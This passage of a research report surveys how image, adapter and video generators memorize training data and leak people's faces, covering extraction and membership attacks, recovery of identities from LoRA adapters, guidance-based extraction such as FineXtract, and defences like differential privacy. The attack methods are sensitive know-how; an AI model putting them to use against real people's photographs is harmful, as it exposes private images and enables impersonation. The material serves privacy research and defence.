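Bonnaire and colleagues studied how training time affects whether a model copies faces. They trained models with about four million weights on between 128 and 32,768 portraits from CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and converted to greyscale. They counted a generated face as a copy if its distance to the nearest training face was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. This relative test avoids counting a face as a copy just because the portraits all look alike.

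The models began to make good new faces after about 100,000 training steps, however many portraits they had trained on. They began to copy their training faces later, after roughly 300 steps for each face in the set. At that rate, copying would start at about ten million steps for 32,768 faces and at 300,000 steps for 1,000 faces, which is also when Majhi and Bagchi's 1,000-picture model began to copy. After 11 million steps on the 32,768-face set, the model's error on unseen faces was still close to its error on the training faces, so it had barely begun to overfit.

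Developers who stop training between the two points get new faces and hardly any copies, and a bigger training set widens the gap between the points. Bigger networks reach both points sooner. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025), by a second group using a different network, reports the same near-proportional delay.

The figure of 300 steps per image is much less reliable than the proportion. Bonnaire and colleagues used a plain training method, and Adam, which is more common, needed far fewer steps in their checks on synthetic data. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained on 10,240 CelebA portraits and saw copying begin at around 100,000 steps, about 30 times sooner than that figure predicts.

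The researchers wanted a warning sign of copying that doesn't require generating thousands of images. They measured how sharply the model's error on a picture curves when the picture changes slightly. The average values for training faces and unseen faces diverge just as copying starts to rise rapidly, so developers could use the measure to decide when to stop training. But the value for a single face did not predict how often the model would copy that face. Even a developer with full access to the model therefore can't use this measure to tell someone whether their photograph is at risk.

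### Repeats, captions and guidance

The proportional delay describes when a model starts to copy in general. With billions of pictures, that point is presumably far off, and Stable Diffusion copied some pictures earlier mostly because they were repeated in its training set. A picture that appears 100 times gets 100 times the weight in the formula for the perfect denoiser, and in ordinary training, fitting it well reduces the total error 100 times as much. Nasr and colleagues extracted pictures most often when the training set held at least 100 near-duplicates of them, though they had searched where duplicates were common. Even 100 copies make up less than one in a million of the training pictures.

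Repetition in the training data partly explains why images can be extracted. When Nasr and colleagues removed near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and retrained the model, the number of images they could extract fell only from 1,280 to 986.

A prompt makes copying easier, because it tells the model which picture to head for. The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) reports that models which take no prompt are safer against extraction. Text-to-image software also exaggerates the prompt's effect. At each step it runs the network with the prompt and without it, giving two guesses at the clean picture, *p* and *u*, and continues from

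*u* + *g*(*p* − *u*),

where *g*, the guidance scale, is greater than 1. Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, worked out what this does to a memorized picture *x\**. At the first step the input is pure noise, so the guess without the prompt is close to the average μ of all the training pictures. If the network's training error on the picture and its caption is low enough, the guess with the prompt is already *x\**. The software then continues from μ + *g*(*x\** − μ). With *g* at 7, whatever sets that picture apart from the average enters seven times over. The next step starts from a mixture that contains this, so even the run without the prompt leans towards the picture.

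The final image is a copy if both runs settle closely enough on *x\**. Any gap between them at the last step is multiplied by *g* − 1. The derivation assumes that the network makes ideal predictions, so it explains how copying can happen but not how often it does.

Stable Diffusion memorizes some training images partly because of an unintended effect of how it encodes prompts. Its CLIP text encoder splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into a sequence of 77 lists of numbers. Most prompts have fewer than 77 tokens, so version 1.4 fills the empty places by repeating the marker that ends the text. CLIP's training makes the list for that marker a summary of the whole caption, so a short prompt gives the image network the same summary 30 or more times. Kim and No (2026) found in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*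 that every memorized prompt in earlier studies had fewer than 40 tokens.

Researchers collected 458 prompts that reliably reproduce a training picture. Blanking the text encoder's embeddings of the prompt's own words left the images broadly similar to the originals, while keeping only those embeddings ruined the images. Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses a different text encoder that pads differently, and the vulnerability largely disappears. The number of pictures extracted from one version of a model is therefore poor evidence of how many can be extracted from the next.

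Kim and No cite earlier work by Somepalli and colleagues, which found that very specific captions also promote copying. A person's full name that appears with only one picture is an extremely specific caption.

### Unusual faces or ordinary ones

Many researchers expected unusual pictures to be the easiest to extract. Once a network has learned the common patterns, most of its remaining error comes from pictures that fit none of them, and it can reduce that error only by memorizing those pictures individually. Researchers had seen this in networks that sort pictures into categories.

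Nasr and colleagues tested whether image models reproduce training pictures that were not repeated. They ranked the training pictures by how far each one's CLIP embedding lay from those of its 1,000 nearest neighbours, then tried to extract the most unusual. Imagen reproduced three of the 500 they tried, and each of the three was unique in its training set. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000. The Imagen result shows that a large model can reproduce a picture that was not repeated in its training data. It doesn't show that unusual pictures are at greater risk, because the researchers did not run the same test on ordinary unrepeated ones.

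Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) made the comparison in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* and got the opposite answer. They began with artificial strings of symbols, built by rules that were sometimes much more common than others, so that they could calculate exactly how unusual each string was. Every training string was different. During training, the model reproduced strings made of common parts before strings made of rare parts.

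The same order appeared with faces. The researchers trained a model on 10,000 CelebA portraits until 29.2% of its output was copies, and estimated how typical each portrait was from 40 labels such as "bald" or "wearing lipstick". On average, the model reproduced the more typical portraits earlier. The same happened in a run on 1,000 portraits, in which copies reached 98% of the output. In the larger run, the model also overproduced common features just before it began to copy.

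Both findings can be true because a picture that is easy to detect is not necessarily easy to reproduce. Nasr and colleagues also ran membership tests, which check only whether a picture was in the training set, and the strangest-looking pictures were the easiest to detect. A model handles an odd picture very differently depending on whether it was trained on it. The difference is smaller for a typical face because the model has already learned most of what it needs from thousands of similar faces. That also leaves it less to learn before it can reproduce the face exactly.

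The 2026 result is limited to small models that took no captions and were trained until they copied heavily. It concerns the order in which models reproduce their training pictures, with typical ones first and rare ones following after enough training. In a model trained on billions of captioned pictures, repetition and captions probably matter more than whether a face is typical. Still, the result undercuts the idea that an ordinary face is safe because it blends in.

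Some pictures seem easier to memorize than others, whatever the model. Nasr and colleagues found that a diffusion model and an older type of model had memorized 244 of the same pictures, when about ten would be expected by chance. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) describes a similar overlap in image generators that work like language models, building a picture token by token. Two of them reproduced the same five training pictures. Extraction also took far less computation than it does from diffusion models. The researchers attributed this to model size; one of the two had 2.1 billion weights.

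### Knowing a face without copying a photograph

When Nasr and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a recognisable picture that was not a copy of a training picture. The nearest training pictures were all more than 0.3 away, twice the threshold. The model had learned what Obama looks like from many photographs and could generate a new one. The picture does not count as extraction under the definition above, although a new likeness is what an impostor needs.

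Verma and colleagues estimated how many training pictures of a person an image model needs before it can imitate their face. They chose 400 celebrities and 400 politicians and counted each person's training pictures by searching captions for the name and checking the faces with a recogniser. They then had Stable Diffusion generate 1,000 close-ups of each person and measured the average similarity between these and the real pictures. After sorting the people by number of training pictures, they looked for the point at which similarity jumped. For versions 1.1 and 1.5, this was 364 pictures for celebrities and 234 for politicians, and for version 2.1 it was 527 and 369. Well below those numbers, the similarity scores were close to zero, about what two strangers would get. The scores reached 0.5 for the people with the most training pictures.

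Fifteen people who rated the images without knowing the purpose largely agreed with the automatic scores (a rank correlation of 0.85). Some results did not seem to fit the threshold. The actor Thandiwe Newton came out recognisably with what seemed to be only 172 pictures, but she had another 12,177 under the earlier spelling of her first name. Cacee Cobb had 706 pictures, well over the threshold, and came out poorly, probably because only six of them showed her alone.

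The threshold is a group average, estimated by comparing different people within finished models. Verma and colleagues did not train new models with more or fewer pictures of one person, which would have cost millions of dollars. They also avoided prompts that matched training captions, so their result doesn't show whether a model can copy a particular photograph. Moderate errors in the threshold wouldn't matter to most private people, though, because the gap between a few pictures and a few hundred is so wide.

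Some generators train only on faces, often to produce artificial people for testing recognition systems. Users of these artificial faces want to know whether any belong to real people in the training data. The usual check finds the closest real face and tests whether a recogniser would accept the match. Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026) showed in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* that this check is close to useless on large collections. At a threshold of one false match in 1,000, it matched practically every artificial face to a photograph in CASIA-WebFace, a collection of 494,000 photographs, even when the generator had never used that collection. With that many comparisons, a face that belongs to nobody should match several hundred photographs by chance.

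They instead compared how similar each artificial person is to the closest real one with how similar each real person is to the closest other real person. A score of 50 means the artificial people are no closer to real people than real people are to each other. Six of the nine sets they tested scored below 50 against every collection. The other three reached 57.1, 68.5 and 93.3.

CemiFace scored highest. Its developers had guided the generator with templates computed from real people. Some of its pictures were actual photographs of those people, but the score stayed at about 89 with those removed. A generator given a real person's template draws that person, as the last section showed, so most of this leak comes from the input rather than the weights. The other two sets leaked much less. They came from generators trained with a label for each person in CASIA-WebFace, which has about 47 photographs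 per person, far below the hundreds in Verma and colleagues' estimates. Measured picture by picture, both sets scored below 30, so the generators had learned something about how the people looked without copying their photographs. A few artificial faces could still be very close to a real person's without showing up in the score for a whole set.

### One or two pictures

The chance of extracting a private person's photograph from a large general model appears to be very low if they appear only once or twice in its training data. Most successful extractions from Stable Diffusion were of images repeated far more often, and it takes a few hundred pictures for a model to learn to draw someone from their name. If no caption gives the person's name, the model has no way to link the name to their face.

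The chance is not zero. Three pictures that appeared only once in Imagen's training data have been extracted, and larger models can memorize more. Stable Diffusion yielded none in 10,000 attempts, but that is compatible with a true rate of 3 in 10,000, at which 48,000 of its 160 million training pictures would be extractable. More recent models have had less scrutiny. Kim and No point out that nobody had systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, a newer openly released generator, for memorization, and the October 2026 audit by Majhi and Bagchi used Stable Diffusion 1.4.

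The risk depends on how often a picture was repeated in the training data, which private people don't always control. Someone whose only photograph spread worldwide as a joke, or illustrated an article that hundreds of sites republished, is in a position closer to Ann Graham Lotz's than to an ordinary person's. They may have no way to find out how many copies a developer collected.

An attacker would also need to know roughly what to ask for. According to *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026), earlier attacks depended on help such as captions, access to the training set or the filtering of huge numbers of images. A successful attack usually recovers a picture that was on the public web when the developers collected it, so extraction does real harm mainly when the picture has since been taken down or should never have been there. LAION, the source of Stable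 Diffusion's training data, contained medical photographs of several patients that had been released by mistake. Someone who already has a photograph of the victim can give it to a generator directly, or adapt a model to it, far more easily than they can search the weights for another.

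## What if a model has been adapted to one person?

Anyone who obtains an image model adapted to one person can usually make new pictures of that person, because that is what the adaptation is for. One attack did this without knowing the word that prompts the model to depict the person. The photographs used to adapt the model are harder to recover. In the most detailed tests, which used pictures of objects and pets, an attacker recovered about a quarter of the photographs from fully retrained models and 4% from small adapters.

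### Three ways to teach a model a face

A general image model usually can't draw a private person on request, because it was trained on too few pictures of them, with no name attached. Developers commonly add a person in one of three ways. All three train the model to remove noise from pictures, as described in the last section, but they differ in which numbers the training may change.

DreamBooth changes most or all of the image network's weights. As *TARA* (2025) describes it, the developer supplies three to five pictures and ties them to a rare word such as "xlo", which means little to the model beforehand. Training on captions like "xlo person" alone would tend to make the model draw the same face whenever anybody asked for a person. The software therefore also trains on pictures of people in general, which the unmodified model generated, and minimises

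(error on the person's photographs) + λ · (error on the generated pictures),

where λ sets how much the second part counts. The result is a second copy of the whole model, and *LoRAShield* (2025) notes that full models often take up more than five gigabytes.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. If a layer's weights form a table *W* with *m* rows and *n* columns, the adapted layer uses

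*W* + α*BA*,

where *B* has *m* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *n* columns, and α sets the strength of the correction. The number *r*, called the rank, is small. A layer of 1,000 by 1,000 has a million weights, but at rank 16 its correction needs only 32,000 numbers. Only *B* and *A* go into the file, which is the kind of adapter described in the first section. The adapters that Yao (2024), in *Risks When Sharing LoRA Fine-Tuned Diffusion Model Weights*, trained for Stable Diffusion 1.4 hold 1.6 million numbers, or 6.4 megabytes at four bytes each. Most people who make such adapters use DreamBooth's rare word and handful of pictures too, so the two names often appear together.

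Textual inversion adds a word to a model's vocabulary without changing the model's weights. Stable Diffusion 1.4 represents each word as a list of 768 numbers, and training searches for a new list that makes the model draw the person. At four bytes per number, the file is 3,072 bytes, 1.5 times the size of a face template. Like a template, it works only with the model it was made for. Textual inversion reproduces fine detail less well than DreamBooth.

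Some systems, such as Arc2Face and HeyGen's video model, use a person's template or recording each time they generate, instead of adapting the model to that person. The company can remove someone by deleting that material and anything computed from it.

Generators that need only one photograph have also widened the range of victims. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos of real people from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan over 41 days. People who were not celebrities made up 55.8% of the targets, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies of other sites. Many of the videos probably started from a single ordinary photograph, which open video models can animate without further training.

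### A few pictures and one name

Stable Diffusion 1.4 has at most 22 bytes of weights for each picture in its training set. Yao's adapters have 6.4 megabytes for three to six photographs. That is at least a million bytes per photograph, more than an uncompressed picture of 512 by 512 pixels takes up.

Each picture is also repeated far more heavily during adaptation. The pictures that Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion in 2023 made up only a tiny share of its training set, even counting their near-duplicates. In an adaptation set of five photographs, each one is a fifth of the training material on that person, and typical training software goes through each about 200 times. Every photograph's caption also contains the same rare word, which no other picture shares, so someone who knows the word knows most of the caption.

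The experiments on small models in the last section showed that spare capacity doesn't by itself cause copying. A careful developer can stop training once the model draws the person in new poses and before it starts repeating the photographs, but this is very difficult with only one photograph. *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024), usually called weights2weights after its method, measured how closely generated faces matched the real person by comparing templates. Ordinary LoRA training on several pictures scored 0.69. With a single picture the score fell to 0.43, because the adapter had fitted the picture instead of the person.

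### Recovering the person without the name

People who share an adapter sometimes keep its trigger word private and may expect this to protect them. Yao tested this with an attacker who had the adapter and the public base model, but no photographs, captions or trigger word. Yao trained a network on public portraits of 5,000 people until it could turn an adapter's weights into a substitute for the missing prompt, then tried it on adapters of people who were not in its training data.

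A face recogniser trained on the private photographs identified the right person in 99% of the resulting images and did equally well on images made with the real trigger word. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the figures were 97% and 98% respectively. Two older methods, which try to reconstruct the training pictures from the change in the weights, never got above about 3%. The attack still reached 88% with only the first 32 of the adapter's 128 tables of numbers, so a partial leak was enough to expose most people.

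These images show the person but do not reproduce any particular photograph. The 99% needs some care because it comes from a recogniser trained on the people in question, not from a comparison at a stated false match rate. Yao made all the adapters with one recipe, and faces might be harder to recover from adapters made with other settings.

A newer method with the same access was built for moderators, who often can't trust an uploader's description. In *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026) search for the prompt that best reveals what an adapter was trained on. They measured the distance between images generated from that prompt and reference images of the true subject, where 0 means the same. For adapters of real people, the distance was 0.078, compared with 0.396 for the best competing method without hints and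 0.171 for one that was given pictures of the subject. The method also distinguished an adapter's true subject from a decoy with 98% accuracy.

For a Brad Pitt adapter, the prompt it found contained pieces of his name. But the distances come from CLIP, which responds to a picture's general look as well as to who is in it, and the reference images were also generated. Yao's test is better evidence that the output shows the right face.

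### Adding noise to the adapter

The usual defence against attacks like Yao's is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that the result depends very little on any one example. A training method *M* has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two training sets *x* and *x′* that differ in one example, and any set *Y* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *Y*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *Y*] + δ.

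A smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε at 2, and ignoring the tiny δ, one photograph can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 7.4. But an enrolled person supplies all the photographs, and with five of them the limit rises to e^10, or about 22,000, which is almost no protection. A more basic difficulty is that the adapter couldn't draw the person if the result didn't depend on them.

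Yao tried two such methods. With one of them at ε = 2, the adapter still drew the right person in 98% of images, and the attack succeeded 91% of the time. At ε = 0.1, a very strict setting, the figures were 97% and 71%. The other method, at ε = 2, cut the attack's success rate to 3%, and the recogniser still identified the right person in 91% of the images the adapter generated. Yao rejects this method because those images were much less similar to the originals, and pictures meant to show Elon Musk no longer looked like him. The low similarity is hard to reconcile with the 91% recognition rate, so Yao's conclusion that no existing defence works without ruining the adapter may be a little too strong.

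### Recovering the photographs

*Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2024) presents FineXtract, an attack that tries to recover the training pictures themselves. The attacker has the adapted model, the base model and, by default, the training caption. During generation, FineXtract exaggerates the difference between the two models, which pushes the output towards whatever the adaptation added. It makes many images this way and keeps the ones that recur.

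A copy-detection network scored each result's similarity to the real training pictures from 0 to 1. A score above 0.7 counted as strict success and above 0.6 as loose success. The table gives the percentage of training pictures recovered. "Ordinary prompting" means giving the caption to the adapted model alone and keeping the images that recur.

| Training pictures | Adaptation | Ordinary prompting, strict | FineXtract, strict | FineXtract, loose |
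|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and pets, 4 to 6 per model | DreamBooth | 15 | 25 | 45 |
| Objects and pets, 4 to 6 per model | LoRA | 1 | 4 | 18 |
| One artist's paintings, 10 per model | DreamBooth | 3 | 6 | 22 |
| One artist's paintings, 10 per model | LoRA | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Models found on Hugging Face | DreamBooth | 4 | 13 | 38 |
| Models found on Hugging Face | LoRA | 0 | 2 | 11 |

The last two rows cover ten models that other people had made and published, each with its 5 to 138 training pictures. These rows are the most relevant to the real risk because Wu and colleagues did not control how the models were trained.

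Fully retrained models leaked several times as much as LoRA adapters in every test, presumably because training can change far more of their weights. The 15% result for ordinary prompting also matters for services that never release the model, because a user who knows the caption might get some of the training pictures out of a DreamBooth model using only a prompt box.

Recovery depends heavily on the caption. On DreamBooth models of four artists, FineXtract recovered 35% of the pictures by the loose standard when it had the caption and none without it. But Wu and colleagues could often work out key words, such as the artist's name, from the weights, and using a three-word caption guessed this way recovered 15%. A random string of letters may be harder to guess than "Monet", though Yao's attack didn't need to guess the word.

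Some training choices reduce the leak. A smaller share of pictures leaked from larger training sets. Blanking out random squares in the training pictures cut the loose rate from 35% to 8%, but the blanks turned up in the generated images and made them largely unusable.

None of the percentages in the table was measured on portraits of enrolled people. Faces might be reproduced more often, since a general model already contains most of the information needed to draw one, and small models copy typical portraits early in training. Enrollment photographs with varied poses and backgrounds might be reproduced less often. A few percent is a reasonable guess for LoRA adapters of people, but it is only a guess.

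Other attacks need more than a finished file. In *MineGrad* (2026), the attacker recovered training data after tampering with the base model and the adapter before the victim started training. This is a risk for people who adapt a model they downloaded from a stranger, even if they never mean to publish the result. Adaptation can also expose people in the original training data. *Shake to Leak* (2024) reported that training a model further on pictures it had generated could make it leak up to three or four times as much of that data.

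### Reading a face in the weights

The weights2weights study tested whether people can directly interpret the numbers in an adapter. It generated several pictures of each of about 65,000 artificial people and trained one LoRA adapter per person. Each adapter was rank 1, covered only some of the model's layers, and consisted of about 100,000 numbers. The study then found the 1,000 directions along which these lists of numbers varied most and represented each person as a point in the space they define.

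Facial traits turned out to be directions in that space. The researchers had labels such as "male" or "narrow eyes" for each artificial person, and they fitted a flat boundary between the adapters with a trait and those without it. If **n** is the direction at right angles to the boundary, then

θ_new = θ + *c***n**

changes the trait in the adapter θ by an amount set by *c*. The new adapter draws the altered person in every later picture. When they narrowed somebody's eyes in this way, the faces before and after had a template similarity of 0.72, against 0.52 when they asked for narrow eyes in the prompt. Larger changes such as gender left a similarity of 0.45. Picking a new point at random gave an adapter for a realistic person who did not exist.

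They also went in the other direction, starting with one real photograph and searching the space for the point whose adapter reproduced it best. Across 100 faces, the resulting adapters scored 0.64 for likeness, close to the 0.69 for adapters made from several photographs. Someone who has already trained a large collection of adapters can therefore make a new one from a single photograph, which is too little for ordinary LoRA training.

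A program can also read traits without making any images. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, used 10,177 adapters trained on celebrity portraits and predicted 40 facial attributes from the weights alone. Given one adapter for a person with an attribute and another for a person without it, the program ranked them correctly about 90% of the time, though it was weaker on rare attributes. It first had to deal with a peculiarity of LoRA. For any invertible table *G*,

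(*BG*)(*G*⁻¹*A*) = *BA*,

so two files can contain completely different numbers and have exactly the same effect. The program converts every adapter to one standard form before comparing them.

This makes an adapter look a lot like a face template. It is a list of numbers computed from a person's photographs, its position reflects their features, and a generator can turn it back into their face. To work as templates for recognition, adapters made from different photographs of the same person would also have to be close together. That seems likely if one company trains them all the same way, but less likely if different makers use different base models, ranks and settings. *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) found that weights could tell fine-grained art styles apart as well as the original pictures could, but its adapters were also all trained with the same recipe.

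### Services that keep one adapter per customer

A service that deletes a customer's photographs but keeps the adapter can still generate the customer's face. It probably can't recover most of the photographs, so the backgrounds and other people in them are safer than before. But anyone who steals the adapter can also generate the face, which is what an impostor wants. The adapter therefore needs at least as much protection as the photographs had, and a hard-to-guess trigger word adds very little. Like a stolen template, a stolen adapter can't be cancelled, because the customer's face doesn't change.

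All the attacks on finished adapters assume that the attacker has the base model. If that model is openly released, anyone can get it. If it is private, a thief who copies only the adapters can't run them, much as a face template is of limited use without the recogniser that made it. This protection fails if the same breach exposes both, and it doesn't protect against the company's own staff.

The results also support using small adapters rather than full copies of the model, since more of the training pictures could be recovered from the full copies. Either is easier to delete than what a general model has learned from one person's data, provided the company also erases the backups and any copy of the base model that it has merged the adapter into.

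### Adapters of real people on public sites

Many makers of adapters of real people publish them, so no one has to steal them. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable models designed to depict identifiable people. Most were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and users had downloaded them about 15 million times since November 2022. Of the 2,000 they examined more closely, 96% depicted women, with no sign that the women had consented. The subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Making one took as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

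*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) examined 232,164 items published on Civitai up to January 2025. Of these, 94% were adapters, and about 15% of the adapters (roughly 33,000) replicated particular individuals. The counts exclude anything shared privately.

An attacker hardly needs to extract the face of the person an adapter depicts, since the file's name often identifies that person. Extraction matters more for the training photographs, which may include private ones, and for adapters whose uploaders hide the subject. Hosts have mostly relied on uploaders' descriptions and tags. Methods like that of Qiu and colleagues let a host check the file itself, and *LoRAShield* proposes that hosts edit uploaded adapters to block misuse. Both approaches work only on files the host still controls.

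When a host deletes a model, copies often remain available elsewhere. Cui and colleagues examined a site that re-shares models, where 99.6% of the models had come from Hugging Face or Civitai. Of these, 63.0% had disappeared from the original site at least once but could still be downloaded from the re-sharing site. Removing an adapter stops the host's own distribution, which matters for the host's liability, but the person depicted may have to pursue copies on other sites and can't reach those on people's own computers.

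## Do video and voice models reproduce the people they were trained on?

Researchers have found that several openly released video models sometimes copy frames, movements and whole clips from their training data, mostly when the training set was small or the prompt matched a clip that appeared many times. Nobody appears to have published an extraction test on the leading video models of 2026. There is even less evidence about voice models. Some older speech systems store a separate entry for each training speaker, so anyone with the model file can use that person's voice. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to extract a training speaker's voice from the designs that have largely replaced them.

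### Copying a frame, a movement or a whole clip

An image model can copy only a picture, but a video model can copy a single frame, a whole clip, or a movement performed by a different person in another setting. Two studies from 2024 measured these kinds of copying in different ways.

Both use a copy-detection network, which turns a picture into a list of numbers that changes little when somebody crops or flips the picture. Rahman, Perera and Patel (2024), in *Frame by Familiar Frame*, join the lists for all the frames of a clip end to end and take the cosine similarity. For two clips of *N* frames each, this amounts to an average,

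whole-clip score = (1/*N*) Σᵢ similarity(*g*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ),

where *g*ᵢ and *t*ᵢ are the lists for frame *i* of the generated clip and the training clip. A training clip scores 1 against itself, at least 0.8 against a flipped, cropped or rotated copy, and about 0.1 against an unrelated clip.

An average can hide a single copied frame. If one frame in 16 is a perfect copy and the rest score 0.1, the whole clip scores only 0.16. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models*, therefore use the best match between any two frames:

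frame score = max over *i*, *j* of similarity(*g*ᵢ, *t*ⱼ).

The frame score suits privacy better than the whole-clip score, since one frame is enough to identify somebody. It also agreed better with human annotators, who labelled 1,000 generated videos as copied or not. The frame score reached an AUC of 0.995 and the whole-clip score 0.974. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen copied video scores higher than a randomly chosen original one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

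To compare movement, Chen and colleagues compute optical flow, which estimates where each pixel moves in the next frame. They compare the flow in the two videos over three consecutive steps and keep the best match. Many unrelated videos have similar flow because the camera pans or almost nothing moves, so they discard those stretches first. This raised the AUC from 0.758 to 0.974.

Both studies treat movement as a privacy matter because people can be identified by their gait. The motion score is weak evidence of that danger, though, because a high score shows that a model has copied a movement, not that anyone could recognise a person by it. Three steps between frames last well under a second at ordinary frame rates, which is too short for a full stride. The matches Chen and colleagues show also include a waving flag and a plane passing over a road sign.

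### What the 2024 studies found

Rahman and colleagues examined four early video models trained on UCF-101, a public set of clips of people performing 101 kinds of action. They trained one of the models, VDM, themselves and took samples of the other three from the developers' websites. Similarity scores between the samples and the closest training clips ranged from 0.59 for VDM to 0.74 for RaMViD. The website samples may not be typical, because developers choose which ones to post.

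Copies of the training data score well on the usual measure of video quality, which compares the statistics of generated videos with those of real ones. VDM copied least and had by far the worst score, 631, against 151 to 173 for the other models (lower is better). A developer who chose between models on this measure alone would tend to favour the ones that copy.

Copying also fell as the training set grew, as it does for images. VDM models trained on 100 clips scored 0.95 on average, and models trained on 1,000 clips scored 0.83. An image model trained on 1,000 single frames was already making new pictures, but the video model was not, presumably because it had to learn movement from the same few examples.

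Models trained on much more varied material copied less. Four that used WebVid-10M, a collection of about ten million captioned clips, scored between 0.22 and 0.39. But training on a large amount of similar material didn't fully prevent copying. NUWA-XL, trained only on 166 episodes of *The Flintstones* of about 25 minutes each, reproduced part of one episode when asked for Fred and Barney driving a car.

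Chen and colleagues looked for copying where it was most likely, among the most duplicated videos in WebVid-10M. They gave 500 of those videos' captions to four models that had trained on the collection. They also tested RaMViD, which takes no captions. They counted a generated video as copying content if its frame score was above 0.4, and as copying motion if its motion score was above 0.5.

| Model | Training data searched for copies | Videos with a copied frame (%) | Videos with copied motion (%) |
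|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | WebVid-10M | 18.02 | 33.10 |
| ModelScope | LAION pictures | 15.40 | not applicable |
| LaVie | WebVid-10M | 20.21 | 25.25 |
| VideoCrafter1 | WebVid-10M | 3.81 | 19.25 |
| VideoCrafter2 | WebVid-10M | 3.93 | 22.68 |
| RaMViD | UCF-101 | 45.00 | 23.75 |

Except for RaMViD's, these percentages are close to the worst case, and someone typing an ordinary prompt would get far fewer copies. The 0.4 threshold is also looser than the 0.6 and 0.7 that Wu and colleagues applied to adapted image models, so some of the "copies" are probably partial. But the models have clearly memorized some of their training clips. LaVie's developers had added 25 million private clips to its training data, and about a fifth of the videos it generated still contained a frame copied from the public collection. Outsiders can't check how much the model copies from the private clips.

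The LAION row matters most for people who have never appeared in a video. ModelScope is built on Stable Diffusion, and when Chen and colleagues gave it captions already known to make image generators reproduce their training pictures, it reproduced those pictures as video. Rahman and colleagues had recommended starting from an image model to reduce copying. This does reduce copying of video clips, but the video model also inherits any photographs the image model has memorized.

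Neither study's main results include the number of copied frames that showed a recognisable person. UCF-101 consists of videos of people performing actions, so a clip copied from it nearly always shows a real person. For the captioned models, the share is unknown. Of the images extracted from Stable Diffusion, 58% were mainly of people, but that figure comes from a different collection.

Rahman and colleagues also fine-tuned ModelScope's pre-trained network on UCF-101, which is close to what a service does when it adapts a video model to a customer. A model trained from scratch scored 0.74, compared with 0.47 for full fine-tuning, 0.37 for a small LoRA adapter, and 0.30 for changing only the layers that handle movement. Full retraining also leaked more than LoRA in adapted image models. But a service that wants its model to learn a customer's face can't train only the movement layers, because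 those don't determine what the person looks like.

A developer can also catch some copies during generation. Chen and colleagues found that the gap between the model's predictions with and without the prompt is unusually large when the prompt leads to a memorized video. Using the largest gap in any frame to detect copied frames gave an AUC of 0.892 after a single step, which took 0.7 seconds, and 0.978 when averaged over all 50 steps. A service could use this check to stop a generation early and ask for another prompt. It would not stop someone from generating copies with an open model on their own computer.

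### Newer models and the problem of undisclosed training data

Hardly anyone has repeated this work on newer systems. *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (October 2026) still describes video as relatively underexplored. It also distinguishes between copying from training data and copying a picture or clip that the user supplied. Nearly all the research concerns copying from training data, but most current video services also accept pictures or clips as input.

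A researcher normally has to know what was in a model's training set to prove that it copied a training clip. In *VidLeaks*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three models with documented training data, AnimateDiff, Mira and InstructVideo. They left out CogVideoX, HunyuanVideo and Wan because the developers had not disclosed their training data. This January 2026 study is the newest systematic test, but it covers older models and tests only whether a clip was in the training set (membership), not whether the clip can be recovered from the model (extraction).

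The test for whether a video was in the training data needs only the video and the ability to prompt the model. A captioning program describes the video, and the model generates several new videos from that description. Two signs suggest that the original was in the training data. Some generated frames are unusually similar to its key frames, as measured by CLIP embeddings, and the scenes change in nearly the same way in every generated video, while they vary more for videos the model wasn't trained on.

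The table gives results for an attacker who has only the video, and for one who can also train a classifier on about 1,000 videos labelled by whether they were in the video model's training data. "Detected" is the share of training videos the test identifies when it wrongly flags 1% of videos that were not used in training.

| Model | AUC, video only (%) | Detected, video only (%) | AUC, labelled examples (%) | Detected, labelled examples (%) |
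|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 82.92 | 12.60 | 93.46 | 49.58 |
| Mira | 77.66 | 5.10 | 87.45 | 12.00 |
| InstructVideo | 97.01 | 62.28 | 98.04 | 45.00 |

The detection figures are less precise than they look. When the attacker had labelled examples, the test set included only about 100 videos from outside the training data, so a 1% false alarm rate means one video, and a single unusual video can change the result a lot. That probably explains why this attacker did worse on InstructVideo than the one without labelled examples.

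The bigger difficulty is that Wang and colleagues took the training videos for AnimateDiff and InstructVideo from WebVid-10M, but the videos outside the training data from a different collection, Panda-70M. Videos made by a model trained on WebVid-10M would resemble another WebVid-10M clip more than a Panda-70M clip, even if the model had never processed either. The test may therefore be detecting which collection a video came from as much as whether the model was trained on that video. A fairer comparison would hold back some WebVid-10M clips from training, which means training a new model.

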